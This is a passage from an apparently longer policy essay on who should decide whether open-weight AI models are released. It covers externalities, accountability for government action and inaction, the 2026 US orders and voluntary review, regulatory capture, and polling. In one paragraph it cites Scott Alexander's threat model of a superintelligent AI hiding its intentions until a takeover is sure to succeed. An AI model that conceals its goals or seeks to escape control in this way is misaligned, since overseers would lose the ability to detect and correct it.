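| **Society as a whole** | **+200** | **−100** |
| Does the developer publish? | Yes | Yes |

A developer that considers only its own gain publishes both models, but society is better off only with the first. Users' enthusiasm doesn't distinguish the two, because users gain 300 from each. Demand data have the same limitation, since they measure how many people want a model but not the losses of people who never used it.

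The strangers' loss is the release's marginal risk, which is very hard to estimate. Suppose all the harm would come from a single attack causing a loss of 50,000. An expected loss of 200 then means a 0.4% chance of the attack, and an expected loss of 500 means 1%. The release is worthwhile if the chance is below 0.8%, but no existing test can measure such a small probability precisely.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people could settle such conflicts themselves by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. In that case, the strangers would pay up to 500 to stop the more dangerous release, and the developer and users would accept anything over 400. But millions of people could be harmed, and they don't know which of them will be. Paying one developer to withhold its weights would also encourage others to threaten to publish theirs.

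Making the developer pay for the harm wouldn't fully solve the problem either. The developer would gain 100 from releasing the less dangerous model but owe 200 for the harm, so it would withhold a model that benefits society.

The market can also produce too few open models. Suppose publishing a model's weights would cost a developer 50 in lost sales, while users would gain 300 and strangers would lose 100. Society would gain a net 150, but the developer would keep the weights private. Externalities can therefore justify a subsidy for some models and a restriction on others.

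They don't show that a government would choose well. Officials might block the less dangerous model by mistake, or protect a favoured company. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised colleagues who compared real markets with ideal governments. The fair comparison is between the mistakes developers would make and those a real regulator would make, including the burden of restrictions that fail because a developer in another country publishes a similar model.

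### Is leaving weights alone a policy?

So far the example treats the market as something that exists before the government acts. Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, attacked this idea in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). A factory owner can set terms for workers partly because the law forbids them to use the factory without permission, even peacefully. Workers have power over the owner because the law lets them withhold their labour. Wages depend on what each side can refuse, which is largely set by law, so a government influences wages even when it leaves them to the market.

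The market for AI models depends on legal rules in the same way. Laws on trade secrets and computer crime help Anthropic keep its weights private, and contract law supports its ban on distillation. If courts decided that copyright doesn't cover weights, Moonshot might find it harder to charge companies that host K3. The chip controls that left Moonshot short of computing power are also law. Changing any of these rules could change how many developers publish their weights and what they earn, so there is no natural level of open release that a government could leave alone.

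Hale's argument refutes the claim that a government stays neutral by not restricting weights, but it doesn't show that the government should restrict them. The bread market also depends on property and contract law, and few people think this justifies letting the government decide who may bake bread.

Permitting an outcome is also different from designing it. Friedrich Hayek, a leading defender of free markets, agreed in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that every state has to act, and that asking whether it should "interfere" is misleading. But he distinguished general rules, such as a highway code, from orders telling people where to drive. American lawmakers didn't decide that Moonshot should publish K3 or that Airbnb should use Qwen. The same rules let OpenAI keep its best models closed and let customers pay for them.

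The difference between a market outcome and a government choice is one of degree. A government that funds open-weight developers to gain influence abroad, as the committees say China does, is partly designing the outcome. The United States did less when it promised open models a supportive environment in 2025, but still more than if it had never considered the subject. Following NTIA's 2024 advice not to restrict weights for the time being was also a policy, even though companies still decided which models to publish.

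## Who answers for the result when government shapes the technology?

If leaving weights alone is a policy, officials should have to answer for it, just as they should for a restriction. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship in which someone has to justify a decision to others, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. For decisions about open weights, this suggests four tests:

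- Can people tell who made the decision?
- Did the decision-maker publish reasons?
- Can the people affected challenge the decision, in court or elsewhere?
- Can voters remove those responsible, directly or through someone they elect?

Officials who call open release inevitable escape all four. Suppose criminals use a published model to shut down a hospital, and a senator asks the Commerce Secretary why the government allowed the release. If the secretary replies that somebody would have published a similar model anyway, the reply implies that nobody in government decided anything, so there are no reasons to give, no decision to challenge and nobody to remove. Saying that the market chose has much the same effect, because it attributes the decision to a few developers and millions of customers, none of whom chose the overall result or holds public office.

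The excuse is sometimes true. No American official could have forbidden Moonshot to publish Kimi K3, for example. But officials can still answer for what they did control, such as whether they tested the model quickly and warned hospitals about what it could do.

A government can also decline to restrict weights and be open about that decision. In 2024 NTIA invited public comments, then published a report under its own name explaining why it preferred monitoring to restrictions, so people who disagreed knew which agency to challenge.

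### Designs that work like laws

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that some technical designs resemble legislation, because they determine how people live for a long time afterward. His best-known example is the low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches. Winner wrote that the New York official Robert Moses had them built low to block buses and thereby keep out poor and Black visitors. Later scholars doubted this, partly because buses were already banned from those roads.

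Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester is more relevant to open weights because nobody had to intend the result. Researchers at the University of California, a public university, developed the machine and bred tomatoes firm enough to survive it. Each harvester cost more than $50,000, so it suited large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody voted on the harvester, though a bill to close 3,400 farms would have been fiercely debated.

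American chip controls may have given Chinese companies that were short of computing power a reason to publish their models' weights. In his July post about K3, which onusoz (2026) reproduces in full, Dean Ball says China's open-weight strategy is partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". If he is right, American officials helped bring about that strategy without ever having to defend it.

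Lawrence Lessig was more worried about governments that do this deliberately. His *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) lists four things that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, prices and the design of what people use. A government that wants drivers to wear seat belts can pass a law, run a publicity campaign, subsidise insurance discounts or require cars that won't start until the belt is fastened.

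Lessig accepted that governments will regulate through law, social norms, markets and architecture, which includes the design of software. He objected to indirect regulation that hides who is responsible. One of his examples is a 1988 federal rule that barred doctors at publicly funded family-planning clinics from discussing abortion. A patient who heard nothing about abortion would probably take the silence as her doctor's medical advice, when it was government policy.

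Officials could hide a restriction on open weights by privately persuading Hugging Face and the big cloud companies to drop a model. Customers would see only that the model was gone, and would blame the companies.

The Supreme Court made a related argument in *New York v. United States* (1992). Congress wanted states to find disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, which few communities want nearby. Under a 1985 law, a state that failed to arrange disposal by 1996 would have to take ownership of the waste and pay for any resulting harm. The court struck down this provision. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when the federal government orders states to regulate, voters may blame state officials while the federal officials behind the policy remain "insulated from the electoral ramifications of their decision".

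State leaders had helped negotiate the law, so the dissenting justices thought it odd to strike it down for the states' sake. O'Connor answered that federal and state officials might both prefer an arrangement that let them avoid personal responsibility for choosing a site. The ruling limits what Congress can demand of states, not companies. But a cloud company might also prefer a quiet arrangement with officials to a public fight, and the officials could then say the company had made a business decision.

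### Why politicians avoid the decision

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit. His main reason is that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size.

Suppose a restriction on weights costs companies and users 200 units but prevents attacks that would have cost the public 300, a net benefit of 100. If people feel losses twice as strongly as gains, the costs count politically as 400 against a benefit of 300, and the politician who imposed the restriction loses more support than they gain. The real imbalance is probably worse, because a start-up knows what it lost when it had to give up a model, while a hospital never learns that a restriction saved it from an attack.

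Weaver listed several ways to avoid blame, including keeping an issue off the agenda, passing the decision to someone else and adopting an automatic rule. A computing threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 operations, is partly an automatic rule. It spares officials some difficult decisions about individual models, though elected legislators voted for the EU's threshold.

### Six kinds of government action

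The table applies the four tests to six ways the American government has influenced, or could influence, access to AI models. The last row describes the kind of warnings Ball predicted in his July post.

| Action | Known decision-maker? | Public reasons? | Way to challenge it? | Way to remove those responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Yes, through recorded votes and a signature | Usually, in debates and hearings | Yes, on constitutional grounds | Yes, at elections |
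| Published rule | Yes, an agency and its head | Yes | Usually, through comments and courts; much less for export rules | Through the president |
| Entity List decision | Partly; a committee from several departments | Yes, but brief | The listed company can appeal to the committee; its customers have no such procedure | Through the president |
| June 2026 orders to Anthropic | Yes, the Commerce Secretary | No | A lawsuit, probably too slow | Through the president |
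| Unpublished voluntary review | Partly | No | Hardly any | Only if voters learn who decided |
| Warnings to deter use of Chinese models | The agency, but perhaps not whoever wanted the warning | Possibly weak ones | Hardly any, because nothing is binding | Only if voters recognise the policy |

A statute provides the most accountability, but it doesn't guarantee enforcement. The votes on the 2024 TikTok law are public, and the company got a Supreme Court ruling within nine months of President Biden signing it. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcing the law.

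Most agencies must invite comments on a proposed rule, and people can ask a court to strike down a rule that is unreasonable. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from both the comment requirement and this court review, so the government could issue an export rule on model weights without any consultation.

A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury votes on which companies are on the Entity List. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. The committee publishes a short explanation for each listing, which in Z.ai's case refers to China's military modernisation, but not how each department voted.

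The orders to Anthropic clearly came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Commerce often sends private letters of this kind to chip exporters, and public rules often follow. The article adds that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Published reasons would have made that suspicion easier to confirm or dismiss.

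Six days after the first order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence he had, who would decide when access could return, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. If those models did, the order would have given little protection. Congress can ask such questions about any secret order, but these members had to piece together the basic facts from press reports and conversations with experts.

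Anthropic had proposed letting the government block unsafe models, but it objected to the procedure. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The voluntary review is harder to assess because much of it is secret. President Trump's order creating it, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), is public, but the framework officials wrote to carry it out is not. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will see the details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, using tests that may be classified.

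Several officials, rather than a single office, will run the review, and they have not clearly defined a "state-of-the-art" model or a national security risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called a similar difficulty "the problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, each can plausibly say somebody else was responsible for the result.

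Officials have good reason to keep some of this secret, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know which kinds of model the review covers or who has the final say. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, told Nolan that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime" in secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, also objected to the secrecy.

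Companies can formally refuse to take part, but MacCarthy calls the review "voluntary in name only" because the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. The secrecy also affects companies outside the review. Nolan reports that open-weight developers aren't sure whether they could submit a model, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. If that happens, open-weight developers could lose business because of an exemption that was supposed to spare them.

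### Pressure without a rule

Ball expected the administration to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, which he described as its best strategy. Agencies would issue soft law, meaning nonbinding guidance and warnings. He gave the hypothetical example of a Federal Reserve bulletin warning that Chinese models may contain backdoors, and added that such a warning "needn't be that well justified". Banks and other regulated companies would drop the models to avoid trouble with their regulators. Ball warned against frightening the big cloud companies too much, because start-ups would then turn to less reputable hosts.

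This would work because a compliance officer, at a bank for example, gains very little by approving a cheaper model and could lose their job if an examiner later objects. If the bank itself rejects the model, no official has to defend a ban.

Ball's prediction has come true only in part. In September three federal agencies warned about Chinese distillation, but they signed the warning and made specific accusations, which the companies could dispute. The disclosure plan that Reuters, in The Straits Times, called a "name and shame" campaign is closer to what Ball had in mind, but in November it was still only an idea. Cursor promised to explore phasing out Chinese models after a congressional inquiry, whose chairmen at least published their findings under their own names.

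An agency that finds a backdoor in a model should warn people, so not every warning is a way of avoiding responsibility. The four tests are still useful in such cases, because an agency with real evidence can usually publish enough of it for outside experts to check.

American courts have sometimes treated informal pressure as censorship. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that the commission's conduct was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. In 2024 the Court unanimously confirmed that officials may not use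 threats to make private companies suppress speech.

A developer could try the same argument about weights, if a court accepted that restricting them burdens speech. But a bulletin like the one Ball imagined would be very hard to challenge, because it contains no threat and only has to make companies nervous to work.

### Who answers for not acting?

When a government decides not to act, no official has to sign the decision, and courts rarely review it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

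Congress can change this by giving an agency a duty to decide. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not refuse to regulate greenhouse gases from cars for reasons unrelated to the Clean Air Act. The agency had to judge whether the gases endangered the public or explain why it couldn't. A law on open weights could similarly require an agency to report every six months on whether published models had crossed a danger threshold, and to justify any decision not to regulate those that had. This would make the monitoring that NTIA recommended mandatory without requiring a ban.

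No such law exists, so officials could exempt open models from the voluntary review without explaining why. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies. Officials may still be undecided. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that they told companies in August they were considering whether to include open models.

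The best argument for waiting is still Scott Alexander's. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that political effort should go to dangers that give no warning. His main example is a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would try to hide its intentions until it was sure to succeed. By contrast, he expects criminals who hack with open-weight models to do billions of dollars in damage before a ban. He is more afraid of biological attacks, but notes that most bioterrorists have been incompetent. Among the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list, the median number of deaths is zero.

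Alexander's argument also has some merit on grounds of accountability. Weaver's theory suggests that a disaster reverses the politics, because officials then fear blame for inaction. The public would be much more willing to accept the burdens of a restriction, and legislators could vote for one openly. Officials who imposed a restriction earlier, against strong opposition, might have to rely on private letters and unpublished frameworks.

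The main objection, that nobody can recall the weights published in the meantime, is more serious if Congress is slow. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3. If Congress needs a year to respond to the first disaster and developers keep up that pace, they will publish about three more generations of models before a law takes effect.

Congress can act quickly, as it did when it passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But frightened legislators may give away more power than they realise. In 2013 a leak revealed that the government had used one section of the law to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, under a legal interpretation it had kept secret. Congress had granted the power in a public vote, but most voters did not know how officials were using it.

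It is also unclear how large the first disaster must be before governments act. Alexander counts the attack on Hugging Face, along with 11 September and COVID-19, as evidence that governments react after the event. But by December, Congress had passed none of the bills that followed the Hugging Face attack. In November the FBI warned about ARTEX, which attackers mostly ran on Chinese open-weight models, and the warning led to no known restrictions on such models within three weeks. Perhaps these incidents were too small, or three weeks is too soon to judge. But if it takes a much worse attack to change people's minds, waiting is more harmful than Alexander suggests.

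The victims of that attack won't have agreed to wait either. Alexander admits that accepting such losses sounds callous, but he thinks open models may be the easiest way for ordinary people to own the AI they depend on rather than rent it from a few companies.

### Capture, censorship and unelected developers

A government that restricts open-weight models becomes responsible for the resulting harm, including harm from its own mistakes. One danger is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competitors. Companies with a lot at stake lobby hard, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against them.

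Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, accuses Anthropic of proposing remedies for distillation that would amount to banning most Chinese open-weight models in the United States, which would protect its own sales. He also expects any government review to move more slowly for open models, partly because closed developers have better lobbyists.

Some of Lambert's fears have not come true so far. He wrote on 12 July that open models had no major company advocating for them, and that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay the most capable ones within about six months. Twelve days later, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published their letter defending open weights. By December the government had imposed no ban and had reportedly exempted open models from its review. Powerful companies therefore lobby on both sides, and regulatory capture could lead to an unjustified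 exemption as easily as an unjustified ban.

Campaign money makes it harder for voters to trust either result. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that political groups tied to OpenAI and Anthropic spent more than $55 million on the 2026 races, supporting candidates from both parties. In the poll it describes, about 85% of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio were concerned about such spending. One of the poll's two sponsors campaigns for strong AI regulation.

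Censorship is another danger. In his March conversation with Lambert on Interconnects, Ball predicted that governments would want control over AI both for legitimate security reasons and for "bad power-seeking reasons", since people might use AI to challenge those in power. He called open weights "the insurance policy" because citizens could keep running them on their own machines. An official with broad power to block "dangerous" models could remove this protection, and might be tempted to block models that help critics of the government.

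Restrictions also cost developers money. Ball wrote in June (quoted in Willison, 2026) that a developer recovers much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of government delay is expensive. He was writing about closed models, but an open-weight developer that hopes to attract users or sell hosting could lose its lead in the same way. If the reasons for a delay are secret, neither the developer nor the public can tell whether it was worth the money.

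Developers also do badly on the four tests when the decision is left to them. It is clear that Moonshot published K3, but Moonshot had no duty to justify the decision to people who might become victims of an attack. Those people had no procedure for objecting beforehand, and would struggle to sue a Chinese company afterwards. Voters can't dismiss Moonshot's managers or Mark Zuckerberg, and Meta's other shareholders can't dismiss Zuckerberg either, because he controls a majority of shareholder votes. Users can influence a developer by switching to another model, but a hospital that never used the model can't.

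Private companies make many decisions that affect strangers, and people usually accept this if the possible harm is small or the victims can get compensation. For most open-weight models, which are far from the frontier, a company's decision is probably good enough. The case for a public decision gets stronger as the possible harm grows and compensation becomes less realistic.

A mistaken restriction is also easier to correct than a mistaken release. Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, and a new government can repeal its predecessor's ban, but nobody can recall model weights once they are released. A wrongful restriction can still do permanent harm, for example by bankrupting a start-up, but elections and courts offer some remedy. The government is therefore the better body to make the most dangerous decisions, provided that people can see what it decides and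 why. The orders and the review of 2026 mostly did not meet that condition.

### What the public thinks

There is little polling on open weights, and the clearest result is old. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI). According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models, 23% supported it, and the other 30% took neither side. AIPI simplified the question because it assumed that most people wouldn't know what weights were.

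Time reported that a second AIPI poll, from June 2024, suggested voters might be broadly sceptical of open-source AI, but it described open source as releasing a model's source code, which is different from releasing its weights. AIPI also campaigns for caution about AI. Both polls came before DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3, so respondents could not have been thinking of the cheap Chinese models that many American companies now use.

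More recent polls concern AI in general. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, 65% preferred mandatory government review of advanced models and 22% preferred voluntary review. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults the following week, 80% would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. That could include an open-weight model, but people might answer differently if they knew a ban would not remove foreign copies.

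Poll results can depend heavily on wording. In AIPI's June survey, 63% chose a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's when the only alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety measures. Respondents would probably answer very differently if asked whether to "ban dangerous open models" than if asked whether start-ups should be free to use them.

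People want someone to control AI but have little trust in anyone to do it. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports a July survey in which fewer than one in five people trusted big technology companies to manage AI, and nearly half trusted none of the institutions listed, including Congress and the Trump administration. The survey was paid for by the Little Tech Association, which opposes a ban on Chinese open models. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that 52% of voters saw big technology companies as the greater threat to the country's future, while 47% chose big government. A survey by the free-speech group FIRE (2026) found that 72% were concerned that AI regulation could be used to criminalise criticism of officials.

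The November 2026 elections provide little evidence of what voters think about open weights. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined AI with data centres, and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion about Kimi K3. The Democratic victory doesn't show support for a particular AI policy either. According to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

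The elections also gave voters an indirect way to punish those responsible for this year's decisions, because Trump was not on the ballot and can't run for president again, and Lutnick and the director of the National Security Agency were appointed.

But from January, committee chairs in the new Democratic majorities can use subpoenas to demand answers, and Senator Ed Markey suggested there would be many. Lau and colleagues describe Democratic plans to investigate Nvidia's chip sales, safety incidents at AI companies and government surveillance. A committee could also demand the text of the voluntary review and ask which officials exempted open models from it, and why.
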